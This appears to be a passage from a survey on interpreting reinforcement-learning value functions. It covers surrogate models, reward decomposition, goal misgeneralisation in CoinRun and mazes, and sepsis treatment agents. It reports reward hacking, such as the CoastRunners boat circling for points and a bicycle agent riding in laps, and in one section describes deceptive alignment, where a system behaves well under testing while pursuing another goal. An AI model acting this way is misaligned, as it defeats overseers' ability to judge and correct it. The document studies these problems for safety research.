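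The grader had accepted only answers in a particular format, so the strengthened features partly reveal what training rewarded. The same comparison might show that training rewarded something the designers didn't want, such as flattery. But it can detect only changes that the autoencoder's features capture, and a feature that grew stronger may represent a habit that was rewarded rather than something the model pursues in new situations.

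## Can a value function be made readable?

Instead of inspecting the agent's network as it is, people can produce something simpler to read, either after training or during it. After training, an inspector can fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the opaque value function. This doesn't affect the agent, but the imitation may be poor. During training, designers can use a value estimate or a reward that people can read. No imitation is needed then, but the readable part may not be the part that chooses the actions.

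### Fitting chess values to human concepts

AlphaZero's network outputs a value between −1 and 1, which predicts the result of a chess game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted surrogates to this output. The first used only the player's lead in each type of piece:

v̂ = tanh(w₁ × pawns + w₂ × knights + w₃ × bishops + w₄ × rooks + w₅ × queens + b)

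The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If a pawn had a weight of 0.2 and a queen 1.8, with b = 0, a lead of one pawn would give a value of 0.20 and a lead of one queen 0.95. A lead of a queen and a pawn would raise the value only to 0.96, because the game is already nearly won with the queen alone.

McGrath and colleagues chose the piece weights that best matched the network's output on 100,000 positions. Chess books usually count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. The fitted weights approached these values after 128,000 of the network's million training steps.

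*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) estimated piece values from the results of 10,000 games. Those estimates measure how much each piece contributes to winning. To see how much each piece matters to the network's predictions, an inspector needs weights fitted to its value output. A gap between the two sets of values could show that the network misjudges a piece.

A second surrogate used six scores from Stockfish, a conventional chess program. The score for material (the pieces each side has) began to predict the network's value after 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important from 32,000 steps. Control of space contributed only late in training and had a low weight.

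These piece weights depend partly on the fitting method. Minimising the squared error gave weights that McGrath and colleagues considered too low, so they minimised the absolute error instead. That judgement assumes a correct answer, which makes the weights' agreement with conventional piece values slightly less impressive. The researchers also warn that their concept-based methods show correlation, not causation.

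A surrogate can't represent anything its inputs leave out. The piece-count formula gives the same value to any two positions with the same pieces, even if one is a move away from checkmate.

The largest errors can show what is missing. McGrath and colleagues also trained a probe on the network's activations to predict Stockfish's overall score, and it accounted for more than three quarters of the variation. Among the worst 0.05% of its errors, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did in 12 positions, and in all of them White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's score can ignore a capture in progress because its search follows the exchange to the end, while AlphaZero's network has to look ahead a little by itself. These errors had a common cause that an average would have hidden.

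### Trees that fit well and play badly

In *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018) imitated the Q-values of DQN agents with decision trees. They built a separate tree for each action. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the state, such as whether a car's velocity is above some threshold. Each series of results ends at a leaf, and in their trees every leaf has its own weighted sum of the features. The inspector can follow a state to its leaf and read the weights.

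They measured the trees in two ways. Fidelity is how closely a tree's Q-values match the network's, which they report as the average absolute error and the root mean square error. Play performance is the score of an agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value in the trees. The results below compare their method with M5, an older way of growing trees, when both learned from experience recorded during the DQN's training. The errors are average absolute errors.

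| Game | DQN score | M5 tree: error | M5 tree: score | Liu and colleagues' tree: error | Liu and colleagues' tree: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −126.4 | 0.183 | −178.7 | 0.467 | −154.6 |
| Cart Pole | 175.5 | 19.1 | 50.0 | 13.8 | 145.8 |
| Flappy Bird | 123.4 | 0.016 | 78.3 | 0.019 | 97.6 |

The M5 tree matched the network more closely in Mountain Car and Flappy Bird but played worse in all three games. Liu and colleagues noticed that trees like M5 often chose bad actions in key situations, such as when the pole in Cart Pole was tilting fast. They blame the recorded experience, much of which comes from early in training, when the DQN still made many poor moves. M5 gives all of it equal weight, while their own method gives more weight to recent steps.

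An average can hide such failures. Suppose one surrogate is off by 0.01 in 990 states and by 0.5 in the ten states beside a cliff, so its average error is 0.015. Another is off by 0.02 everywhere, so its average error is higher, although it is much safer to rely on near the cliff. The second surrogate has the lower root mean square error, 0.02 against 0.05, because that measure gives more weight to large errors. But this measure isn't a reliable safeguard either, since M5 also had the lower root mean square error in Mountain Car and Flappy Bird.

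An agent chooses between actions using only the differences between a state's Q-values, so the size of an error matters less than whether it changes the order of the actions. For a safety inspection, it would make sense to report fidelity separately for states where a wrong choice is harmful, and to measure it on the differences between the actions' values as well as on the values themselves.

The best trees were trained on the finished DQN's play. They scored about 16% less than the DQN in Cart Pole and Flappy Bird, and in Mountain Car their average score was 19% more negative. These lower scores are a drawback for someone who wants to replace the network with the trees, and they are also a sign of how much of the agent's behaviour the trees fail to explain.

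Even a faithful tree can be hard to read. The Mountain Car surrogate had about 450 leaves, although the state is only a position and a velocity. In Flappy Bird, the trees split on the brightness of single pixels, so each split was simple but had no obvious meaning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* similarly describes trees that imitate a policy as interpretable only as far as their size allows.

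### A readable potential for a taxi

Kim, Jang and Han (2025), in *VRAIL*, made a readable value estimate part of the training. Their agent plays Taxi, a game in which a taxi must pick up a passenger on a small grid and drop them off at the right place. They train a DQN for 100 epochs, then fit a simple formula to its state values. The formula becomes the shaping potential for the next 100 epochs, and the cycle repeats 20 times.

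The linear version of the formula is

V̂ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₉x₁₉

where the 19 features describe the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. In this version, moving one column to the right changes the value by the same amount wherever the passenger is waiting, so the formula can't represent getting closer to the passenger. The quadratic version can, because it has a weight for every pair of features, but this means 361 weights to read instead of 19.

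All ten runs of the linear version converged, compared with nine of ten for the quadratic version and eight of ten for an ordinary DQN. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because if the linear version and the DQN were equally reliable, both failures in their 20 runs would still fall on the DQN about 24% of the time. The linear version took an average of 736 epochs to reach a reward of 5, compared with 718 for the DQN and 660 for the quadratic version. Readability therefore did little harm to training here, but the test was easy. The grid has 25 squares, the passenger can be in five places and there are four destinations, which makes 500 states, few enough to store in a table. The designers also supplied the features in advance. When Kim and colleagues removed most of the rewards from the game, the method "didn't work well at all".

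Across the ten runs, the linear version gave its highest average weight to having the passenger in the taxi. This makes sense because having the passenger is a necessary step toward completing a delivery.

But the ranking may not be meaningful where it compares a passenger weight with a destination weight. The passenger is always in exactly one place, and so is the destination. If the formula has one feature for each place, as seems likely from the total of 19, adding 1 to every passenger weight and subtracting 1 from every destination weight changes that comparison but leaves every value the same. The gap between two passenger weights, such as "in the taxi" and "waiting at the kerb", doesn't change, so it is still meaningful.

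The weights also describe the guidance given to the agent, which need not match its goal. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so the same deliveries would remain optimal even if passenger possession had the lowest weight in the potential. The DQN still chooses the actions, and it is as opaque as before.

An agent trained on shaped reward learns V − Φ, as in the corridor example, and Kim and colleagues don't describe adding Φ back before they refit the formula. Without that step, the potential would alternate between V and zero from one cycle to the next if training were complete and the fit exact. If training were incomplete, the final weights could lie anywhere in between.

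### One value for each kind of reward

Many rewards are sums of parts that designers already understand, such as a bonus for delivery and a penalty for damage. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train an agent to predict each part separately. If the reward is r = r₁ + r₂ + …, the Q-value splits in the same way:

Q(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) + Q₂(s,a) + …

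Suppose a warehouse robot can take a short route past a fragile shelf or a long route around it.

| Part of the reward | Short route | Long route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Damage | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Energy | −0.10 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |

The totals show only that the robot prefers the short route, while the parts show that it does so for the earlier delivery, despite expecting more damage there. When there are many parts, Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the explanation by looking for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the delivery advantage is enough, because 0.30 is more than 0.15.

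The parts are informative only if they describe what the agent will do. An earlier method, HRA, trains each part as if the agent would later act for that part alone. In a grid world with a treasure worth 15 and a gold bar worth 10, an HRA agent stood next to the treasure, which would have ended the episode if taken, and kept walking into a wall. With γ = 0.99, bumping into the wall first lowers the treasure's predicted value only to about 14.85, and the gold part adds the value of fetching the gold, so the sum is higher than 15, a total that no single course of action could collect. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by evaluating every part under the action with the highest total value, and they prove that the parts then converge to the correct values when the values are stored in a table. In the grid world, a neural version also came very close to the true values and learned the best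 policy.

Decomposing a value function lets a person check its parts separately. For example, a part that covers only penalties should never have a positive value. Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive values for such parts in an HRA agent, and traced them to early mistakes by the optimiser that the learning rule had amplified. They probably would not have found the error by looking only at the total value.

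Their Lunar Lander agent, which had to land a rocket, had a different problem. Near the landing pad, its choices depended mostly on shaping bonuses for speed and distance, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. Potential-based shaping would have cancelled out of the comparison between actions, so either these bonuses had a different form or the agent had learned the wrong values for them. Designers would want to know about either.

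The method might also have shown why the agent died in lava in Crafter. If the health part of the reward favoured lava and the achievement part favoured staying alive, the two bars would show the trade-off. But the method couldn't reveal anything the reward leaves out, because there would be no bar for it. Each part is also still the output of an opaque network, so a large value for "delivery" doesn't show what in the state caused it.

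*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) notes that earlier ways of splitting a reward either required prior knowledge of the environment or lowered performance. *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of saliency maps and decomposed rewards on non-experts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* cites this study as a sign that such explanations may help laypeople, but adds that the explanations need further steps before anyone can act on them.

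### Short rewards and symbolic formulas

Designers can also simplify the reward before training. *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for finding a reward that speeds up learning but is nonzero in only a few states. Shaping with V* makes learning as easy as possible but puts a reward or penalty in almost every state. In this method, the designer limits the number of states with nonzero reward, for example to five besides the goal. The method then searches within that limit for the rewards that make good actions stand out soonest, requiring that any policy that is best under the new reward is also best under the original one.

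The first test used a grid of 49 states divided into four rooms. A handmade reward, with +1 for good actions and −1 for bad ones in five chosen states, led the agent to a worse policy. Optimising the rewards in the same five states fixed this. In a second task, where the agent had to pick up a key before going to the goal, it failed to learn from the original reward but succeeded with five extra rewarded states. One of the largest rewards was for picking up the key.

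A person can check such a reward completely by reading a short list. However, Devidze and colleagues measure readability by counting rewarded states, and five states described by thousands of pixels might still be hard to interpret. The method also needs the solution to the original task, or a good approximation, before it can design the new reward. Unlike the search for a simpler equivalent of a learned reward, it makes the training signal readable without making the agent's own value estimates any easier to read.

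Symbolic formulas are another kind of short description. For example, the corridor's values follow the rule V = 0.9ᵈ⁻¹, where d is the number of steps to the goal. Unlike the straight line fitted earlier, this rule is still correct 20 steps away. Both formulas are readable and fit the states near the goal, so a close fit there doesn't show which one is correct farther away. But an inspector can calculate each formula's predictions for distant states and test them.

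Researchers have also built potentials from symbolic descriptions of a task. Some start with an automaton, which is a list of stages with rules for moving between them. For Taxi, the stages might be "passenger waiting", "passenger in taxi" and "passenger delivered", with the second given a higher potential than the first. Others start with a statement in temporal logic, such as "eventually pick up the passenger, and after that eventually reach the destination". A person can check every stage and every rule. But because the designer writes these descriptions, a person reading the potential learns what the designer intended, not what the agent has learned.

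### Potentials from a vision-language model

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, replace the designer's rules with the judgements of a vision-language model, a model that takes both images and text. The designer writes a one-sentence goal, such as opening a drawer. The model sees two images of a robot arm at work and picks the one closer to the goal. A second network learns a score r for each image from many such choices, using the formula

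probability of preferring image 1 = eʳ¹ / (eʳ¹ + eʳ²)

For instance, if the scores are 1 and 0, the probability is 0.73. The potential is the score mapped to the range from 0 to 0.9, which keeps it below the reward of 1 for success.

A person can read the goal and check any of the model's comparisons by looking at the two images. Müller and Kudenko checked 10,000 comparisons for each of seven tasks. Accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 75.3%, while always choosing the same position would have scored 49.5%. They showed every pair in both orders, so each position should have won half the time, but on four of the tasks the model chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons. Swapping the images is an easy way to check for this bias and requires no knowledge of the task. The potential is harder to check because it is another neural network.

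The agents learned faster with this potential than with the original reward alone, but only slightly faster on the two tasks where the labels were no better than chance. A hand-designed reward usually worked even better. When the researchers added the learned score directly to the reward, without the potential-based form, the agents learned worse policies on three of the five tasks compared.

A further experiment replaced the model with a program whose accuracy could be set. At 0% accuracy, every label was wrong, so states further from success had a higher potential. The agent learned slowly at first but still learned to open the door. Someone who read that potential correctly would have concluded that the agent was trying to keep the door shut.

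## Does the agent go where its value function points?

The agent with the reversed potential could still learn to open the door because the potential affected only its training. An agent's behaviour can depart further from its learned values when it doesn't use them to choose actions.

### Acting on values and training with them

DQN acts directly on its Q-values, and MuZero uses its value estimates but can choose an action they don't favor, while most actor-critic agents use their critic only during training. *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation* (2011) explains that training aims to make the actor behave like a greedy policy, which always picks the action with the best predicted outcome. The actor can match that policy only if its training runs to completion and its network is flexible enough. PPO instead updates the actor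 in small steps while the critic is still changing, and it trains only on states the agent visits. In other states, the actor and the critic extrapolate separately, and training doesn't force them to agree.

Suppose the actor learned to step right in every state and the critic learned to recognise the end of the corridor, and both were correct throughout training. If someone then removed the reward and extended the corridor beyond state 5, the actor would keep walking past the old end, even though the critic would still give its highest values there.

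Actors and critics also need different information. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The actor only has to detect whether the current part is defective. The critic has to predict all the remaining reward, which also depends on how many parts are left. They trained PPO agents on Procgen, a set of games with generated levels that includes CoinRun. Compared with the features of a shared network, a separate critic's features held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and a separate actor's held 20% less.

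*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) describes critics that receive the level's identity as an input, which the actor does not receive. In each of 16 Procgen games, at least one of two such designs led to a higher average return than an ordinary critic. These critics have no valid input on a level outside the training set, but the actor can play without them.

### A coin at the end of every level

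In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested how actor-critic agents behave in new conditions. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. As in the attribution study, only the coin gave a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In testing, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agents could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

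This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions even though its training reward was correct. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. But on the training levels, going to the right-hand end earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour either goal.

An agent that ignores the coin still hits it by accident fairly often, so the experiment needs a control. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory and ten random seeds, and also tested the agents with an invisible coin. Agents that had trained only with coins at the end earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so they collected almost all of their coins by accident.

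*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports that another such agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that moved and jumped to the right at random. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it could avoid monsters and lava. The invisible coin is a better control than the random program because the agent keeps these skills in both conditions. Armstrong and colleagues raised the success rate to 71.70% with a method that proposes two possible rewards and asks a person to choose between them. The method is proprietary, so the result is hard to check.

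A small change in training also helped. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agent ran past it much less often. Shah and colleagues found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere. The fix is easy for someone who knows that the coin's position is the problem. The original 100,000 levels varied in many other ways, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

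### The critic and the end wall

Langosco and colleagues then tested whether the critic had learned to value the coin. They averaged its output over 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. Because these are averages, the coin may still have raised the value in some images and lowered it in others.

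The agent's policy collects coins in the middle of a level only by accident, so they add little to its expected return, and the critic's low extra value for them may be accurate. The critic's estimate is more clearly wrong at the end of a level with no coin in sight, where it predicts a reward that the agent won't receive.

To compare the critic with the actor, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In a typical episode, the value peaked just before the agent reached the wall and fell once it had passed through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, even though moving on earned no reward and led to a lower value. An agent that followed the critic would have stayed at the wall or returned to it.

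| Test | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the wall | If the goal is to move right | What the actor did | What the critic's value did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin moved | Go to the coin | Run past the coin | Run past the coin | Usually ran past | No significant effect of the coin |
| End wall permeable | No clear prediction | Stay at the wall | Pass through | Passed through every time | Highest just before the wall |

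Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to favour the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Both goals were wrong, and they differed even though the actor and critic shared their convolutional layers. The space behind the wall didn't exist in training, so the critic's values there are extrapolations and are weak evidence of what it had learned. But the test shows that the critic's values can't predict where this agent will go. Langosco and colleagues add that the actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value function.

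### Corners, gems and spare keys

The same group trained a mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese in varying places within a region around that corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, modest variation had been enough, so there seems to be no general rule for how much variation an agent needs.

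In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward didn't distinguish colour from shape, so preferring the gem counts as a wrong goal only if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines.

In the keys-and-chests experiment, having a key was an instrumental state. The agent received a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

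An inspector with accurate Q-values from training could have worked out that picking up a key earned no reward. The inspector would then have correctly classed keys as instrumental, but might have wrongly expected the agent to ignore spare ones. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic only in CoinRun, so it is unclear whether the critic also overvalued spare keys.

Shah and colleagues found a similar effect with shields. Their agent received a reward of 1 for each apple and lost 1 each time a monster hit it, and a shield could destroy a monster. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and it collected fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem, because the agent then also spent time without monsters around.

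A low score in such tests could also mean that the agent can't cope with the new levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this by also scoring agents on the suspected wrong goal, using a score that plays no part in training. In the keys and chests task, this score is the number of keys the agent carries. The test levels have at most three reachable chests, so an agent with more than three keys has collected some it can't use. The results suggest that agents with low rewards were still competent at collecting keys.

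### The dispute over the coin's attribution

The 2020 attribution study found that coins usually raised the predicted value on ordinary levels. Several researchers from the moved-coin experiment tested that study's published agent on their own modified levels. This agent also ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, though it sometimes ran into the coin by accident.

The attribution could still be correct, since the network may well have used the coin to predict reward on ordinary levels. But anyone who took the saliency maps as evidence of the agent's goal would have predicted its behaviour incorrectly.

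The researchers then used the original study's tools on levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer had positive attribution. One feature had clearly responded to coins on ordinary levels, but now several did. Some of these also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none seemed to detect coins in every context. The researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive. They also plotted the value through one episode, and it rose far more as the agent approached the end wall than near the coin.

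A member of the original team agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several objections to the new analysis:

- The game has two slightly different versions. The published agent had trained on the original version, which shows its velocity as grey squares in a corner, but the modified levels came from the Procgen version, which doesn't. The images were therefore less familiar to the network than the researchers had realised.
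- They used the moved-coin levels both to choose which features to examine and to compute the attribution. A coin feature with weaker attribution might not have been chosen, even if it still affected the value. Choosing the features on ordinary levels would have avoided this.
- Lower attribution could mean that the network no longer detected the coin as strongly, or that it detected the coin but gave it less weight in the value.
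- The example images for each feature show only its most extreme responses. A feature that responds weakly to coins can therefore seem to be mainly about coins.

These objections undermine the claim that the published agent's critic stopped responding to moved coins, but they don't affect the main behavioural result. The difference between game versions could have affected how the published agent played, but Langosco and colleagues trained their own agents on the Procgen version and saw the same behaviour, as did Shah and colleagues with other software. The objections also don't apply to the 950-image test, because it didn't require choosing any features, but that test used a different critic from the one in the 2020 study. Researchers could find out whether the published critic values a moved coin by adding and removing coins in the original version of the game and recording the critic's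 output.

Langosco and colleagues found that the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin in their saliency maps, but they cautioned that the coin might still have had some effect on the value.

### Measuring goals from behaviour and internals

We can call something an agent's goal only if we can distinguish pursuing a goal from following a fixed routine. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path through a grid, that the agent is heading for some square or that it reacts by a fixed rule to the type of square in front of it. When they tested this on paths they had generated themselves, a path to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for a path made by copying a memorised route and otherwise moving at random. They warn that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

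*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention counterfactually. In the simplest version, an agent intends an outcome if it would find another action just as good if that action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. A robot that fetches beans to make coffee intends to get the beans, an instrumental goal, if it would skip fetching them when someone else was sure to bring them. Ward and colleagues show that behaviour reveals intention in this sense if the agent adapts optimally to such changes. The CoinRun agent doesn't adapt optimally, so a failure to change course might show only that it can't adapt.

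Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured preferences on a larger scale. They trained 108 PPO agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, either with one goal throughout or with a second goal after the first. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and used its choices to give each object a score. A larger gap between two scores meant a stronger preference. For pairs left out of the calculation, the scores predicted which object the agent chose more often 89.73% of the time. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects, even though they had never had to choose between most of these pairs during training.

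Features of the first goal still attracted agents after they had trained on the second. Someone who examined only the most recent reward could miss this preference. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues found the opposite with the yellow gem. One agent's preferences may therefore not hold for another. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed and didn't compare the scores with the critics' values.

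In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal on a grid described in text, and trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The reconstruction was rough but usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed one, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal might have come from the model representing the grid incorrectly.

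The evidence for this explanation is limited. Some of those moves would match by chance because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstruction, averaging about 87%. Arghal and colleagues got better matches by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes chance matches more likely. Changing activations in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had worked, didn't change the model's moves. So the probes found information about the goal, but this doesn't show that the model used it there.

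The model also picked up keys it didn't need. On grids with no door, where a key was useless, it picked one up in 17% of runs. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this goal came from training rather than from the prompt.

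### When can we say that an agent wants to reach a state?

For an actor-critic agent, the claim needs evidence from both parts. The state itself should attract the actor and raise the critic's value, even without the things that accompanied it in training. These tests could support the claim that a CoinRun agent wants the coin:

| Change to the level | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Move the coin away from the end | Goes to the coin | Value rises as the agent approaches the coin |
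| Remove the coin but keep the wall | No longer reliably heads for the wall | Predicts little reward at the wall |
| Block the usual route to the coin | Takes another route | Value falls only to reflect the delay and extra danger |
| Add a nearer coin in the other direction | Turns towards it | Value rises as the agent approaches the nearer coin |

The last test is a practical version of Ward and colleagues' definition, because it gives the agent another way to get the same outcome. Each test needs many levels and a control with an invisible coin. To check whether the actor and critic agree, an inspector can use a simulator to try every action in each new state, calculate r + γV(s') for each action, and count how often the actor chooses the one with the highest result.

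Telling whether a state is only instrumental requires another test. In keys and chests, the inspector could remove every chest. If the agent still collects keys and the critic's value still rises with each one, the actor and critic both treat keys as worth having for their own sake. If the agent still collects keys but the critic's value no longer rises, inspecting the value function would not reveal the behaviour.

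The CoinRun agents failed the first test, so we can reject the claim that they wanted the coin. Passing every test would justify such a claim only for the kinds of change tested. When an agent has no critic, as with GPT-OSS-20B, the tests of the actor can still show what the agent pursues. To run the tests of the critic, researchers would first have to find a value signal inside the network and show that the agent uses it.

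## Could inspection catch a misspecified objective before deployment?

The CoinRun agent's success on its training levels could not show whether its goal was the coin or the end of the level. Barez and colleagues describe a more serious version of this problem, deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training and testing while pursuing a different goal. They argue that behavioural safety measures are not robust to it, and give this as a reason to study networks from the inside.

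A value function also lets testers check states that are too dangerous or too rare to try. For example, a critic can estimate the value of a state in which a patient is in shock, without anyone withholding treatment. Testers can also feed that state to the policy to see what the agent would do, but the critic adds an estimate of long-term reward. That estimate might show that the critic gives a disaster an acceptable value before any test leads the agent into one.

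The reward in CoinRun was correct, but when the objective is misspecified, the reward is wrong, and a more accurate critic reproduces the mistake more faithfully. Inspection can reveal the mistake only if someone compares the critic's values with what the designers wanted.

### Boats and bicycles

In 2016, OpenAI described an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and scored about 20% more than human players on average. Inspecting an accurate critic would have shown that it rated the lagoon above the finishing straight, but watching one race would also have revealed the problem.

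The 1998 bicycle agent could earn reward by riding in circles because riding away from the goal carried no penalty. Suppose a lap takes it through points 100, 90, 100 and 110 metres from the goal, and it earns 1 for each metre it moves closer. The last column shows what it would earn if the potential were minus the distance to the goal and there were no discounting.

| Part of the lap | Reward for approaching only | Potential-based shaping |
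|---|---|---|
| 100 m to 90 m | 10 | 10 |
| 90 m to 100 m | 0 | −10 |
| 100 m to 110 m | 0 | −10 |
| 110 m to 100 m | 10 | 10 |
| Whole lap | 20 | 0 |

With γ = 0.99 and one step for each part of the lap, shaping gives a small net reward of 3.9 on the first lap. Endless laps add up to only 100, the negative of the starting potential. Riding straight to the goal earns the same 100 from shaping, plus the reward for arriving, so circling has no advantage.

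Under the original scheme, endless laps are worth about 500, while riding straight to the goal at 10 metres a step earns only 96 on the way. The reward for arriving would have to be more than about 440 to make the direct route worth more than the laps. The agent can earn as much by circling 20 metres from the goal as by circling farther away, so an accurate critic would give nearly the same value near the goal as far from it. A designer who expected values to rise towards the goal would notice that they stayed nearly flat.

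The timing of the inspection matters too. Harutyunyan and colleagues' looping grid-world agent got worse as training went on because it took time to discover the loop. An audit of an early copy could have missed the problem.

### Learned treatment for sepsis

Medicine is a harder case because designers can't let a bad policy fail on patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but the best doses remain uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning agent that recommends doses of both.

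*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an agent that learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. The developers split the records into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states. The agent had 25 possible actions, which combined five dose levels for each of two treatments. It received a reward of 100 if a patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. The 18,750 Q-values fit in a table, but the table is hard to read because each state is a cluster of similar measurements rather than a condition that doctors would recognise.

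In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including three of the AI Clinician's developers, applied a standard algorithm to a similar set of 19,275 patients. They warned that the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. If 60% die, for example, and the reward is 100 for survival and −100 for death, aggressive treatment has a value of 100 × 0.4 − 100 × 0.6 = −20. The records contain almost no untreated patients in that condition, so the value of doing nothing is an extrapolation, and any estimate above −20 makes it the preferred action.

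Another agent could decide only whether to intubate a patient, and it chose to intubate noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but had only one way to provide it. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared. Someone who saw only the high Q-values for intubation might have blamed the reward, although the limited set of actions caused the problem.

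The recommendations also depended on how the researchers grouped the patients. With 100 groups, rerunning the grouping algorithm from a different random start produced an agent that agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. So reading one agent's values correctly may reveal little about another agent trained on the same records.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published description because they could not obtain the code. In their example patient, blood pressure stays below the recommended minimum for much of 15 hours while the agent recommends no treatment. They partly blame the reward, which counts long-term survival but gives no credit for restoring blood pressure. They also criticise the original's four-hour time blocks, because a patient's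 pressure can collapse and recover within one block, making it look as if vasopressors were given at normal pressure. However, their own version used one-hour blocks, so long blocks can't explain its behaviour. One patient in a reconstruction also doesn't show how often the original agent would make this mistake.

*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* reports nearly the opposite behaviour. Its agents consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while doctors gave them only about 40% of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. The pattern persisted when the researchers changed the training method. Agents trained for the same disease can give conflicting advice about the patients at greatest risk.

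Researchers can't settle such conflicts by trying each policy on patients, so they use old records to estimate how well it would have done. One method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy recommends, but few patients were treated that way throughout. Patients in Gottesman and colleagues' data had an average of 13 decisions each. If a policy agreed with doctors on a random half of all decisions, it would match a complete history of that length in about one of every 8,192 patients.

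Estimates based on a model of how patients progress vary less, but they can be far too optimistic. In Gottesman and colleagues' test, a value of 50 meant that nobody died, yet the model's estimates reached 70. Jeter and colleagues point out another warning sign in the original AI Clinician paper, where a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors in most of the simulated environments. Researchers could see both problems without inspecting the agent's values.

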